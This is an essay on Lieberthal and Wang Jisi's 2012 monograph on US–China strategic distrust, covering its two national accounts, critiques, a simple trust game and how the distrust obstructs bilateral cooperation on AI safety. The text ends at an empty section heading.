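# Lieberthal and Wang Jisi on US–China strategic distrust, and what it explains about cooperation on AI

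## The 2012 monograph and its two accounts of distrust

Strategic distrust, in the study of US–China relations, is the belief that the other country will pursue its main long-term goals in ways that deliberately harm one's own core interests. Kenneth Lieberthal, an American political scientist, and Wang Jisi, a Chinese scholar of the United States, defined the term this way in *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust*, a monograph of about fifty pages published in March 2012 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Lieberthal and Wang (2012) set out side by side why each country's leaders doubted the other's intentions, and warned that the doubts were growing. Nine years later, in *How to Get China and the US to Stop Distrusting Each Other*, Wang (2021) wrote with regret that the distrust had "deepened rather than diminished". Officials and analysts now often name it as the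 main obstacle to cooperation between the two governments on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), which the monograph does not discuss.

### Origin, definition and method

Both authors had close experience of policymaking. Lieberthal had served on the National Security Council, the US president's foreign policy staff, under Bill Clinton, and directed Brookings' center for China studies. Wang was dean of the School of International Studies at Peking University and sat on advisory boards of the Chinese Communist Party and the foreign ministry, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Insider Offers Rare Glimpse of U.S.-China Frictions* (2012). He told the newspaper that he had neither consulted the government about the study nor sought its approval. His account is therefore an insider's reading of elite opinion and carries no official authority. Its novelty is debatable. The Washington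 Examiner's *Be Unashamedly Wary of China's Rise*, a commentary critical of the monograph's conclusions, accepted that Wang was an insider and that his assessment was unvarnished, but pointed out that the US Defense Department had assessed Chinese strategy every year since the mid-1990s.

The monograph appeared weeks after Xi Jinping, then China's vice president, visited Washington. In a speech there on 15 February, *Work Together for a Bright Future of China-US Cooperative Partnership*, Xi (2012) named four tasks for the two countries and put building "mutual understanding and strategic trust" first. He cited a Chinese saying, "Without trust, one can achieve nothing." Lieberthal and Wang thought his priorities were right, but it was less clear who would act on them. China's top leadership was due to change between the autumn of 2012 and the spring of 2013. The United States would hold a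 presidential election in November 2012, and many senior American officials would probably change even if Barack Obama won. The Obama administration had also withdrawn American forces from Iraq and was turning its attention to Asia, in what became known as the "pivot". In November 2011 it had publicly promised to pay for continued American leadership in the region, whatever happened to the rest of the defense budget.

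Frequent contact between the United States and China had not produced trust about long-term intentions, and Lieberthal and Wang suspected that the distrust was becoming more serious. By the usual measures, the relationship was in good order. The two governments held more than sixty formal dialogues a year, Obama and President Hu Jintao had met ten times by January 2012, and Xi put two-way trade in 2011 at $446.6 billion. Officials on each side also understood the other's position on every major issue. In *U.S., China Must Overcome Mutual Distrust*, a Brookings Institution op-ed, Lieberthal wrote that each government could sense the other's distrust but could not tell which of the other's complaints were sincere and which were propaganda. Even a successful meeting on trade or North Korea could leave that uncertainty unresolved.

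Lieberthal and Wang use "strategic" to refer to expectations about the relationship over the long run, and say they don't mean "military". The word "concerted" in their definition excludes ordinary rivalry, in which two large countries often gain at each other's expense in a market or a negotiation. Strategic distrust begins when leaders believe that the other side's success depends on a deliberate effort to reduce their own country's capabilities and influence. Leaders can hold such doubts and still work sincerely to improve current relations. Lieberthal and Wang feared that the doubts, if nobody dealt with them, would become a self-fulfilling prophecy of general antagonism. The New York Times reported that, at a seminar in Beijing that spring, Lieberthal observed a growing belief on both sides that the two countries would be antagonists within fifteen years.

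*Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (Wang and Lieberthal, 2012) presents two accounts of distrust to show each leadership how the other thought. Wang wrote the account of Chinese distrust and Lieberthal the account of American distrust, and neither edited or tried to influence the other's text. They wrote the introduction, analysis and recommendations together. The English edition puts the Chinese account first, and the Chinese edition, which Peking University issued the same month, puts the American account first, so that readers in each language meet the other country's fears before their own. The Chinese title uses the phrase *zhanlüe huyi*, roughly "mutual strategic suspicion".

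Both accounts describe what Lieberthal and Wang call "a broad stratum of national decision makers", a group wider than the top two or three officials in each capital but not including the general public. Lieberthal and Wang admit that it is very hard to know what leaders really think, as opposed to what they must say and do to meet immediate needs. The evidence is also limited because neither account cites many documents, and Lieberthal relies in places on unnamed officials and on intelligence that readers cannot inspect. The two narratives are best read as expert testimony about perceptions. In them, the two men mostly do not address whether those perceptions were accurate.

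### Wang's account of Chinese distrust

Wang begins by arguing that a stable relationship with the United States serves China's modernization, and that Chinese leaders know it. They had assured Washington that China did not seek to supplant the American role in the world, and had tried to restrain nationalist feeling in the domestic media. They also blamed the lack of trust on American policies, attitudes and misperceptions. Their suspicion went back to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. In the 1950s and 1960s they saw the United States as China's gravest political and military threat. That fear eased when the Soviet Union became the main enemy, but it never disappeared. After the upheavals of 1989, Deng Xiaoping called for "keeping a low profile", a cautious, non-confrontational approach to Washington, largely because China was much weaker and the world seemed to be moving toward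 Western politics and capitalism.

By 2012 much of the Chinese elite no longer accepted that assessment. Wang traces the change to four beliefs that had formed since 2008, the year of the global financial crisis:

- China had become a first-class power. It had come through the crisis, overtaken Japan as the world's second-largest economy and staged the Beijing Olympics and the Shanghai Expo, and its leaders did not credit these successes to the American-led order.
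- The United States was in long-term decline. Its economy had been eight times the size of China's at the start of the Iraq War in 2003 and was now less than three times as large.
- India, Brazil, Russia and South Africa were joining China in challenging Western dominance, and the G20 group of large economies was taking over from the smaller, mainly Western G8.
- China's system, in which a strong political leadership manages both society and the economy, offered developing countries an alternative to Western democracy.

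Wang qualifies the point about American decline. He writes that China's top leaders could see that American power was resilient and knew that a US slump would hurt Chinese exports and lower the value of China's US government bonds.

In Wang's account, growing confidence made China more afraid of the United States, because Chinese elites firmly believed that America's ultimate goal was to preserve its own dominance. On that assumption, a declining United States had every reason to hold back a country that was catching up with it, so each Chinese success gave them another reason to expect American obstruction. Talk of democracy and human rights did nothing to soften this view, since many Chinese saw it as a tool of power politics. Wang reports that this cynicism was so widespread that nobody would openly affirm that Americans believed what they said on the subject. Such suspicion is hard to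 disprove, because anyone who holds it can dismiss a friendly statement as a tactic.

In Wang's account, Chinese leaders' deepest fear is for the survival of Communist Party rule. Since the early days of the People's Republic, they had believed that Washington was pursuing a "strategy of peaceful evolution", the gradual subversion of socialism from within. They saw the same design in American support for the "color revolutions" that brought down governments in former Soviet states, and for the Arab Spring of 2011. They blamed American encouragement of Tibetan exiles for the riot in Lhasa in March 2008. Chinese media reported that the US government backed the Uighur activist whom they accused of staging the violence in Urumqi in July 2009. When Google publicly complained of Chinese interference in 2010, political circles in Beijing suspected the US government of backing the company. Many leaders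 believed that Americans had orchestrated the award of the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo, although a Norwegian committee chooses the winner. Wang reports these beliefs without testing them. They led China to build up its counterintelligence and cybersecurity forces. ChinaFile's *The ‘Two Orders’ and the Future of China-U.S. Relations* (2015) later described protecting this internal order from American disruption as Chinese leaders' main concern in the relationship.

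Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, was China's oldest national security grievance. The United States kept selling the island advanced weapons even though relations across the Taiwan Strait had improved markedly since May 2008. Wang writes that this strengthened the suspicion that Washington would disregard Chinese interests as long as China remained the weaker power. American ships and aircraft had also stepped up surveillance close to China's coast. Chinese commanders regarded this as deliberate provocation because they believed no other country, including Russia, faced such pressure every day. The US pivot to Asia then brought a rotation of Marines through Darwin, Australia, and closer military ties with the Philippines. After September 2001, Chinese strategists had expected terrorism to occupy the United States for about twenty years, leaving China free to concentrate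 on growth. The American withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan suggested to them that this period was ending early.

The economic complaints were more mixed. Many Chinese thought that American politicians were using China as a scapegoat for their economic failures, and they resented the pressure to raise the value of China's currency. Some of the bitterest language concerned China's savings. After the dollar lost value and Congress fought over the US debt ceiling in August 2011, commentators spoke of "kidnapping" and "plundering", even though China's economic leaders saw few alternatives to buying American debt. Chinese officials blamed the US trade deficit largely on US controls on technology exports, which they attributed to political prejudice. In Washington, Xi had asked the United States to relax its controls on civilian high technology as soon as possible.

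### Lieberthal's account of American distrust

Lieberthal opens by saying that strategic distrust of China was not the dominant view among national decision makers in Washington. In his account, most of them believed that the two countries could develop a broadly cooperative relationship by the 2020s, with friction but without fundamental hostility, and they saw advantages in a richer China that took on more of the responsibilities of a major power. They did not consider the relationship inevitably zero-sum, but they regarded China's future as very uncertain and wanted to be ready in case their hopes proved wrong.

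American leaders worried most about the thinking they attributed to Beijing. They saw ample evidence, in the Chinese media and elsewhere, that China regarded itself as the world's number two and assumed that number one would try to hold it back. Some officials concluded that it was prudent to treat China as a country with an interest in weakening the United States, and to interpret its actions accordingly. In his Brookings Institution op-ed, Lieberthal wrote that American officials worried less about China's rise than about a belief in Beijing that China could rise only to the direct detriment of the United States. Wang describes the same expectation of American obstruction that the officials in Lieberthal's account took as a warning sign.

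China's military build-up made the worry more concrete. The People's Liberation Army had acquired an anti-carrier missile, a stealth fighter and an aircraft carrier, and some of its writers argued for limiting what foreign forces could do in the "near seas" around China. American planners concluded that China wanted to be able to keep US forces away from its coast in a war. The United States needed access to those waters to honor its commitments to its Asian allies, so it drew up contingency plans and bought weapons to preserve that access.

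When Lieberthal listed the economic sources of American distrust, the United States was still recovering from the financial crisis and was sensitive to anyone who might exploit its weakness. His list included a cheap Chinese currency and barriers to foreign investment, but two other items stand out for what Americans inferred from them. The first was the theft of intellectual property, which was so extensive that it looked like part of China's development and defense strategy. Hackers operating from China had taken engineering data for the new F-35 fighter as well as commercial secrets. The second was rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and clean energy. China supplied over 90 percent of the world's total and restricted exports, mainly for what it said were environmental reasons. In 2011 foreign firms could obtain enough of the metals only by moving production to China,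 where their technology was at greater risk of theft. The United States, Japan and the European Union took the matter to the World Trade Organization in early 2012, as Pacific Forum recorded. American leaders saw the episode as a preview of how Beijing might behave once it could dictate terms in other industries.

China's political system made all of this harder to interpret. American leaders generally considered authoritarian governments less trustworthy, because such governments worry about stability at home and may stir up nationalism or a foreign crisis to secure it. They are also opaque. In January 2011 the Chinese military first flew its stealth fighter just as the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, arrived in Beijing to restart military talks. Many Americans regarded the flight as a direct insult, but nobody in Washington could tell how well the military had coordinated it with China's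 civilian leaders. Lieberthal criticizes fellow Americans who knew little about how China's government worked for tending to see a single disciplined strategy in the uncoordinated acts of ministries, companies and local authorities. They suspected bad faith when China failed to keep a promise to protect intellectual property, though in many cases the central government could not enforce its policy across the country.

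Lieberthal then explains how distrust could shape policy even though most senior officials did not share it. Some parts of the US government had mandates that routinely produced distrust. The armed forces must plan for the worst case, and they saw a Chinese military that was growing fast, developing weapons against American carriers and satellites, and disclosing little about its plans. The new cyber defense units were not specifically assigned to watch China, but so many intrusions came from Chinese servers, against targets of particular interest to the Chinese state, that many of their staff held the Chinese government responsible. The FBI was swamped with similar cases. Intelligence analysts also had reports of internal conversations in which key Chinese officials took a zero-sum view of the United States, and some analysts gave these special weight because the remarks were not meant for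 the public. Lieberthal notes that the attribution of cyberattacks is uncertain, and that a rise in espionage cases may partly reflect better detection. But these agencies had gained influence since September 2001, and their assessments had become more central to policy.

Congress added pressure from outside the executive branch. Few of its 535 members had studied China closely, and many were skeptical of Chinese intentions because of complaints from businesses in their districts or concern for human rights. Congress required the Defense Department to report every year on China's military development, and reports on that subject tend to be alarming. It also barred the executive branch from spending money on cooperation with China in space and in science more broadly, which removed one possible way of building trust. Senators could use confirmation hearings to check that nominees for senior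 posts were wary enough of Beijing. Lieberthal and Wang note in their joint analysis that defense and intelligence bodies in China likewise assumed the relationship was unfriendly, but Wang's account contains no comparable survey of the Chinese bureaucracy. The monograph therefore explains much better how distrust entered policy in Washington than how it did so in Beijing.

### The asymmetry between the two capitals

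Lieberthal and Wang judged that strategic distrust was closer to being the accepted view in Beijing than in Washington. Leaders in both capitals wanted a normal relationship between major powers. US leaders thought this was quite possible, but not certain, while Chinese leaders thought it much less likely. Lieberthal and Wang suggested that this difference came from China's memory of the "100 years of humiliation" by foreign powers and its awareness that it was still the weaker party.

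The grounds for distrust differed as well. In a radio interview carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2012), Lieberthal explained that Chinese distrust rested much more on history, and American distrust on uncertainty about China's future conduct. Chinese leaders also feared for the stability of their political system. American leaders had no such fear, despite their troubles at home, and worried instead about what a stronger China would do to the international order and to American influence within it. A promise about future conduct might therefore ease American concerns but not Chinese ones, which drew on decades of what Chinese leaders saw as attempts at subversion. Lieberthal and Wang observed that China's deeper doubts about a normal relationship also made officials in Washington more concerned about China's intentions.

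## Why distrust grows, and whether it is the real problem

Wang and Lieberthal used the two national accounts to identify three sources of growing distrust: different political systems and values, poor understanding of how the other side makes policy, and a narrowing gap in power. They expected little change in the political systems and aimed their proposals at the other two. Several reviewers in 2012 doubted that this would help much, because they thought the two countries had conflicting interests that explanation would not remove.

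### The three sources

American wariness of authoritarian government and Chinese fears of subversion reinforced each other. Chinese leaders took American criticism as an attack on their authority, so they found it hard to believe Americans who said they wanted a strong and prosperous China. Neither country was likely to change its political system to reassure the other, so Wang and Lieberthal called these differences structural. Varun Sahni, an Indian political scientist, found that label curious. At a discussion in Delhi in May 2012, published as the Institute of Chinese Studies' *ICS-IIC Roundtable on the Brookings Report* (2012), he suggested addressing differences of identity and culture through intellectual bridge-building.

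Poor understanding of each other's policymaking looked easier to correct. According to Wang and Lieberthal, Chinese state-owned companies mostly made their foreign investments separately and for commercial reasons, but Americans often assumed that they were carrying out a grand strategy. Chinese elites assumed that the US government, especially the CIA, sponsored the American charities, foundations, media and churches that worked in China, and American denials had little effect. These elites therefore blamed Washington for the conduct of private citizens whom it did not control.

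By 2012, people in both countries expected China to overtake the United States as the world's largest economy, a prospect hardly anyone had discussed a few years earlier. This expectation sharpened American suspicions of China's ambitions and Chinese fears of American obstruction. The gap kept closing. In *The Plot Against China?* (2021), Wang Jisi cited estimates that China's economy would reach about 71 percent of the size of America's by the end of that year, whereas the Soviet economy had been less than half the size of America's in the early 1980s. In 2012, Lieberthal and Wang proposed to reduce this source of distrust through closer cooperation on international problems. Such cooperation would not affect the gap itself, and could at most change what each side expected the other to do as it closed.

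### How distrust feeds on itself

Wang and Lieberthal called distrust corrosive because it leads to actions that create more distrust. The process begins when each government misreads the other's conduct as deliberate and well coordinated, though it knows that its own comes from many agencies that are not. Lieberthal had criticized this habit in Washington. Wang later described an extreme form of it in Beijing, where the Communist Party does not distinguish between the White House, Congress, the American media and private organizations, and regards all its American critics as part of one organized campaign of subversion.

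A government that believes it faces such a plan will prepare for the worst. Military planning makes this more likely, because a major new weapon is ready for combat only ten to twenty years after the first decision to develop it, so planners must guess the intentions of leaders who have not yet taken office. Wang and Lieberthal thought both militaries were seeking a degree of certainty that neither could attain, and that this pursuit could justify almost any increase in spending.

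The other side then sees the preparations without the reasoning behind them. The waters off China's coast were the clearest example in 2012. American patrols there angered Chinese commanders, but the United States ran them partly because it was unsure of China's military plans. China's weapons for keeping American forces at a distance then prompted a new American doctrine, Air-Sea Battle, which the Chinese military did not understand and worried about. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look threatening and the other responds in kind. Wang and Lieberthal saw the same pattern in nuclear modernization and in space.

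Domestic politics can make the cycle harder to break. The media in both countries favored unflattering stories about the other, and together with wary defense and intelligence agencies they helped create a settled opinion that officials had to argue against to build trust. Lieberthal added in a Brookings Institution op-ed that distrust makes even well-meant initiatives look bad, so a friendly gesture may not weaken it. An accident could do great damage in these conditions. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001 had already shown how quickly the Chinese public could come to see the United States as an enemy.

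This account is plausible, but Lieberthal and Wang do not trace any particular weapon or policy back to a misreading. A country growing as fast as China might have built a larger navy anyway, and the United States might have responded to it, even if each had understood the other perfectly. In *Strategic Distrust in the Age of China's Rise*, a review of the monograph, Denney (2012) agreed that distrust was producing more distrust. He also thought that Wang's account was more accurate, because the United States really was moving to contain China, and that Lieberthal had not rebutted the charge. If he is right, part of the cycle depended on correct perceptions.

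### Two ideas of how to build trust

The two sides also disagreed about where trust comes from. In Wang and Lieberthal's description, Americans generally expect it to grow out of working together on practical problems. US officials wanted more Chinese help with the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran, intellectual property and climate change before they would speak of the "constructive strategic partnership" that China favored. Chinese officials tended to believe that cooperation would go better if the two countries first defined their relationship, or at least formally committed to it. Americans can see the Chinese approach as a slogan offered in place of action, and Chinese officials can see the American approach as a refusal to commit. Different manners added to the distrust, because Americans valued frank talk about difficult problems and suspected insincerity when Chinese officials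 set those problems aside, while Chinese officials could find the frankness arrogant or insulting.

Three attempts to define the relationship show how this has worked in practice. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin adopted the "constructive strategic partnership" in 1997. According to ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* (2026), a commentary by an American who once interpreted for Chinese officials, a high-level Chinese delegation toured the United States soon afterwards to find out what the phrase meant, and went home without an answer. In 2013 Xi Jinping proposed a "new model of great power relations", which the Obama administration rejected as vague and easy to manipulate. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump seemed to accept Xi's latest phrase, "constructive strategic stability". The commentary warns that Chinese officials will now treat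 any unwelcome American statement as a breach of a consensus that does not exist.

The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo does not regard the phrase as sufficient either. In interviews that Jia (2026) translated in *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit*, he called the new definition the central political outcome of the summit, but said that its survival would depend on execution. The agreement on a definition had not resolved the dispute over Taiwan, the oldest practical dispute between the two countries. Wu considered Taiwan the decisive test and wanted the United States to stop selling it arms.

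### The recommendations and what became of them

Wang and Lieberthal offered their recommendations as illustrations and admitted that they did not agree on every detail. One was to encourage Chinese companies to invest in American factories and infrastructure. American companies with money in China already lobbied for good relations, and the two men hoped that Chinese investors would do the same in Beijing. They also wanted a bilateral investment treaty, which the two governments negotiated throughout Obama's second term but did not finish. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell sharply after 2016, as Beijing restricted capital outflows and Washington tightened its security reviews. Trump has since shown interest in reviving it, but the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* describes growing resistance from Congress and state governors.

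Lieberthal and Wang also urged the Obama administration to finish its review of technology export rules before the November 2012 election. They hoped the new rules would restrict only technologies that clearly affected national security and that China could not readily buy elsewhere. In return, China would explain its political system to American officials, who could then judge whether China had broken a promise in bad faith or because it had weak control over local authorities. The American reforms mainly eased trade with allies, and from 2018 the United States tightened its controls on technology for China.

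The military proposals were the most ambitious. Wang and Lieberthal wanted the top leaders of both countries to work out which deployments would let China defend its core interests while the United States kept its commitments to its allies. They hoped these talks would lead to mutual restraint on the most destabilizing new weapons. In 2014 the two defense ministries agreed to notify each other of major military activities and adopted rules for safe encounters at sea. They added rules for encounters in the air a year later. These steps lowered the risk of an accident but did not limit the weapons either side could build.

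The two countries had no shared definition of a cyberattack and did not know each other's red lines, so the monograph called for a common vocabulary and agreed norms. The clearest result came in September 2015, when the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell for a time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

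Lieberthal and Wang proposed that the United States and China hold regular three-country dialogues, one with Japan and one with India, to keep Asia from splitting into rival camps. Neither became an established channel between the governments. The United States instead revived the Quad, a grouping with Japan, India and Australia that leaves China out.

By then the overall American approach had changed. The Trump administration's national security strategy of December 2017 openly described China as a competitor that wanted to displace the United States in Asia. *Rising to the Challenge* (Allen, Hass and Jones, 2021) said that by 2019 strategic rivalry had become the "new baseline reality" of the relationship. The governments had tried the easier recommendations but not the most demanding ones, so it is unclear whether the full program would have reduced distrust. The record does show that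 such a program is hard to start when many officials on both sides already regard the other country as an adversary.

### What the two men have said since

Wang Jisi has become more pessimistic. In 2021 he argued that the two governments had long kept an implicit bargain in which the United States would not openly try to destabilize China's internal order and China would not intentionally weaken the US-led international order. The bargain required restraint from both sides but little trust, and Wang thought it had begun to break down in 2017. He urged both governments to restore it by accepting that the Communist Party's hold on power was secure and that the United States would remain the strongest influence on the global order.

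At a forum for young scholars in June 2025, Wang recalled the study he had written with Lieberthal "over ten years ago" and said that matters had worsened since, and at a faster pace (Pekingnology, *Between Trust and Tension*, 2025). He did not think anyone could reverse the trend. That December, he also doubted that more knowledge brings more trust (The Star, *Beyond bipolar*, 2025). He noted that Mao and Nixon had managed a degree of strategic trust while knowing little about each other's countries, whereas there were now "more hawks on both sides". He said disputes about intentions were far harder to settle than disputes about facts, such as China's growth rate, because each side could cite its own evidence about intentions. Greater understanding, he said, would "not necessarily" lead to less competition. He still favored more dialogue, but he put the chance of a military conflict within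 ten years at 30 percent.

Early in 2026 Wang published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with David Lampton, an American specialist on China. According to Sinica Podcast's *Edge of Ruin*, they argued that the rivalry had become self-reinforcing and that the greatest danger was an accidental war. They also thought the two countries could still stabilize relations if each made room for the other in the international system, according to a summary by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). Wang still describes a cycle, as he did in 2012, but he now puts more weight on preventing a war than on dispelling suspicion.

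Lieberthal returned to the subject in 2017 as one of seven specialists interviewed in *Avoiding War*, by Dollar, Hass and colleagues. The central question in the introduction to that discussion was whether and how the United States would use military power to penalize China for seeking dominance in East and Southeast Asia. Five years earlier, Lieberthal had asked how to persuade each side that the other did not mean it harm.

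### The objection from conflicting interests

Yaping Wang, an editor at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised the most serious objection within weeks of the monograph's publication. In *Is U.S.-China Distrust Inevitable?* (2012), she pointed out that American and Chinese leaders already knew each other's positions on the main disputes. After years of argument, Beijing understood why Washington sold arms to Taiwan, and Washington understood why Beijing objected. The same was true of American surveillance off China's coast. Each side carried on because it disagreed with the other and wanted to change the other's behavior. She thought the military part of the relationship might be zero-sum, meaning that every gain for one side is a loss for the other, though she did not conclude that the whole relationship was. She expected closer contact to create more occasions for friction.

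Others thought distrust was the wrong diagnosis. At the Delhi roundtable, Sahni said that states in a world without a government can be expected to distrust one another over the long term. C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign policy analyst, said in the discussion published by the Institute of Chinese Studies that the real problem was structural, with power shifting from one country to the other while their economies depended on each other and their values diverged. He saw distrust as a problem for diplomats, who had to work out how to communicate during such a change. The more hawkish Washington Examiner commentary argued that if the two countries' shared security interests were as obvious as American policymakers supposed, there would be no shortage of trust. It called trust "a very slender reed" for American security to rest on and recommended stronger military deterrence.

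Yan Xuetong, a Chinese scholar of international relations, agreed that trust was missing but thought countries could cooperate without it. His examples in *Let's Not Be Friends* (2013) included Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, China and the United States in 1972, and Reagan and Gorbachev on nuclear weapons. He argued that states cooperate when shared interests make it safe and productive, and that trust results from this cooperation. He also described "preventive cooperation", in which countries with conflicting interests agree to keep the conflict under control. In the late 1990s, for example, Beijing and Washington agreed to stop aiming nuclear weapons at each other.

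In *The Mechanics of Trust* (2012), the political scientist Leif-Eric Easley had already objected to an earlier version of this argument, complaining that Yan treated trust as something two countries either had or lacked. Easley saw trust as a matter of degree, which could spiral up with cooperation or down without it. In his view, trust between the United States and China had fallen after 1989 and recovered somewhat after 2001.

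Wang and Lieberthal had allowed for much of this criticism. They wrote that distrust had objective as well as subjective causes, and that its growth might be unavoidable. In that case, they argued, leaders should seek as much cooperation and as little conflict as they could despite their distrust. But the two gave no plan for doing so, and Yan's preventive cooperation comes closer to one.

### A test with a simple game

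A simple game shows when distrust can prevent cooperation and when conflicting interests are enough to prevent it. In it, two governments must each decide whether to hold back a new weapon (cooperate) or deploy it (defect), without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative figures below give the payoff to the government making the choice.

| | The other side cooperates | The other side defects |
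|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating yields 4*p* on average, and defecting yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when *p* is at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it deploys the weapon. At 70 percent it expects 2.8 and 2.7, so it holds back. Trust is a matter of degree here, as Easley said, but a small change in it can reverse the decision. Two governments that would both prefer the outcome worth 4 may end up with 2 each because neither is confident enough in the other.

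Now suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 instead of 3. Defecting is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from cooperating at any probability. Even a government certain that the other will cooperate gets 5 by defecting and only 4 by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no level of trust makes cooperation the better choice. Yaping Wang's argument about Taiwan and coastal surveillance is, in effect, that those disputes resemble this second game.

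In practice, a government knows its own payoffs but has to guess the other's. The political scientist Andrew Kydd bases his theory of trust on this uncertainty in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as the belief that the other side is trustworthy, meaning that it prefers returning cooperation to exploiting it. In the game, a government that gets 3 from exploitation is trustworthy and one that gets 5 is not. Since an untrustworthy government always defects, a trustworthy one needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival is also trustworthy before it cooperates. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) analyze US–China mistrust using the philosopher Russell Hardin's idea of trust as "encapsulated interest", in which one party trusts another because it believes the other has its own reasons to take the first party's interests into account. On both views, deciding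 whether to trust a government partly means judging its interests.

The game also helps explain the cycle that Wang and Lieberthal described. A frightened government and an aggressive one both deploy the weapon, so an observer cannot tell from the deployment alone which kind of government is behind it. An observer who remembered this would not become more suspicious. Distrust deepens when the observer overlooks the other side's fear and sees only aggression. Wang and Lieberthal hoped to correct this kind of misunderstanding.

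Governments can also change the payoffs. If inspections or early warning raise the payoff for cooperating when the other side defects from 0 to 1, the level of trust required falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The threat of sanctions before the 2015 cyber commitment instead made theft less rewarding. Repetition can help even when exploitation pays 5. If each side would answer a betrayal by defecting in every later round, cooperation remains worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least 1/3. These are ways to make cooperation safe, as Yan recommended, with less confidence in the other side's goodwill.

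Kydd argues that to raise trust itself, a government must do something that an untrustworthy one would consider too great a sacrifice. He partly explains the end of the Cold War this way, pointing to Soviet concessions such as the deep cuts in forces in Eastern Europe that Gorbachev announced in 1988. Trustworthy and untrustworthy governments alike give up very little by agreeing on a description of their relationship or holding another round of talks. Mutual restraint on new weapons would have been much stronger evidence of good intentions, but each government would have had to take a risk before it had that evidence.

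## How distrust obstructs cooperation on AI safety

Writers on US–China cooperation over AI often mention mistrust, but no work has come to light that applies Lieberthal and Wang's monograph to AI by name. The closest in its ideas is *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) by Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It describes a "trust deficit" in AI and, like the 2012 monograph, contrasts Western and Chinese ideas of where trust comes from. It does not cite the monograph, and it takes the idea of the security dilemma from the political theorist John Herz. In a second article, Xiao writes of "growing strategic mistrust" and a possible "cycle of escalation", again without mentioning the monograph. The parallels between the 2012 text and the disputes over AI are therefore an interpretation that none of these writers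 has endorsed.

### Suspicion of motive

Many people in China suspect that Americans promote AI safety to hold China back. Wang described a similar suspicion about climate policy in his part of the monograph with Lieberthal. Many Chinese economists and opinion leaders, he wrote, regarded the discussion of climate change as a Western conspiracy to stop developing countries from catching up. In their view, Western countries blamed human activity for global warming to sell low-carbon technology and constrain economies that still needed to expand production. Wang added that China's leaders, many of whom had scientific or technical training, might not believe this, but that they ran a political risk if they echoed Western calls for a green economy too warmly, because China's growth would depend on fossil fuels for decades.

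Gregory Kulacki, then East Asia project manager at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, disputed this passage within weeks. He wrote in *China in Focus #4* (Kulacki 2012) that he had followed Chinese propaganda for a quarter of a century and had never heard a commentator on Chinese television express the conspiracy theory. Instead, he wrote, state television had spent months showing a clip about environmental awareness several times an hour. He accepted that some Chinese might hold the view, but said the government was not promoting it. This does not refute Wang, who was describing economists and opinion leaders and had made an exception for the top leadership, but it suggests that such suspicion can be common among the elite while the government publicly supports the cause.

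Kulacki judged suspicion by what state media tell the public, and by that test the suspicion about AI is the stronger of the two. In September 2026 Chinese state media denounced an American proposal to slow AI development as a ploy to delay China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and others), describes the reasoning behind such reactions. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the discussion of AI safety. Others thought that a government truly afraid of advanced AI would restrain its own companies first. Some also saw a historical pattern in which the United States proposes negotiated limits when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

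Anyone who believes in this pattern can explain away an American offer to talk as easily as an American refusal. Asia Times reported that, before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

The suspicion about AI also has firmer grounds than the climate theory had. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says these export controls are explicitly designed to safeguard an American advantage in AI. A Chinese official can accept that AI is dangerous and still doubt the purpose of an American safety proposal. Many seem to accept the danger. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to keep AI under human control at all times.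 Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety grew by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in a column carried by Jewish World Review. The column concluded that the hard part was persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is "not another name for holding China back".

This suspicion obstructs inspection most. To verify that a frontier model is safe, outsiders may need its training data, code and weights, the numerical values it acquires in training. Geopolitechs reported that some Chinese experts worry joint testing would let American intelligence collect information on Chinese companies. Chinese officials would probably refuse any deep inspection, which would make safety promises difficult to verify. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarized a compromise proposed by Cai Cuihong,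 a scholar at Fudan University. She favored exchanging incident reports and methods of evaluating models, provided that both sides did so equally, but said China would not accept reviews "defined unilaterally by the US".

Americans also have doubts about Chinese initiatives. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that some people in US policy circles saw it as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains.

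### Misreading how the other side makes policy

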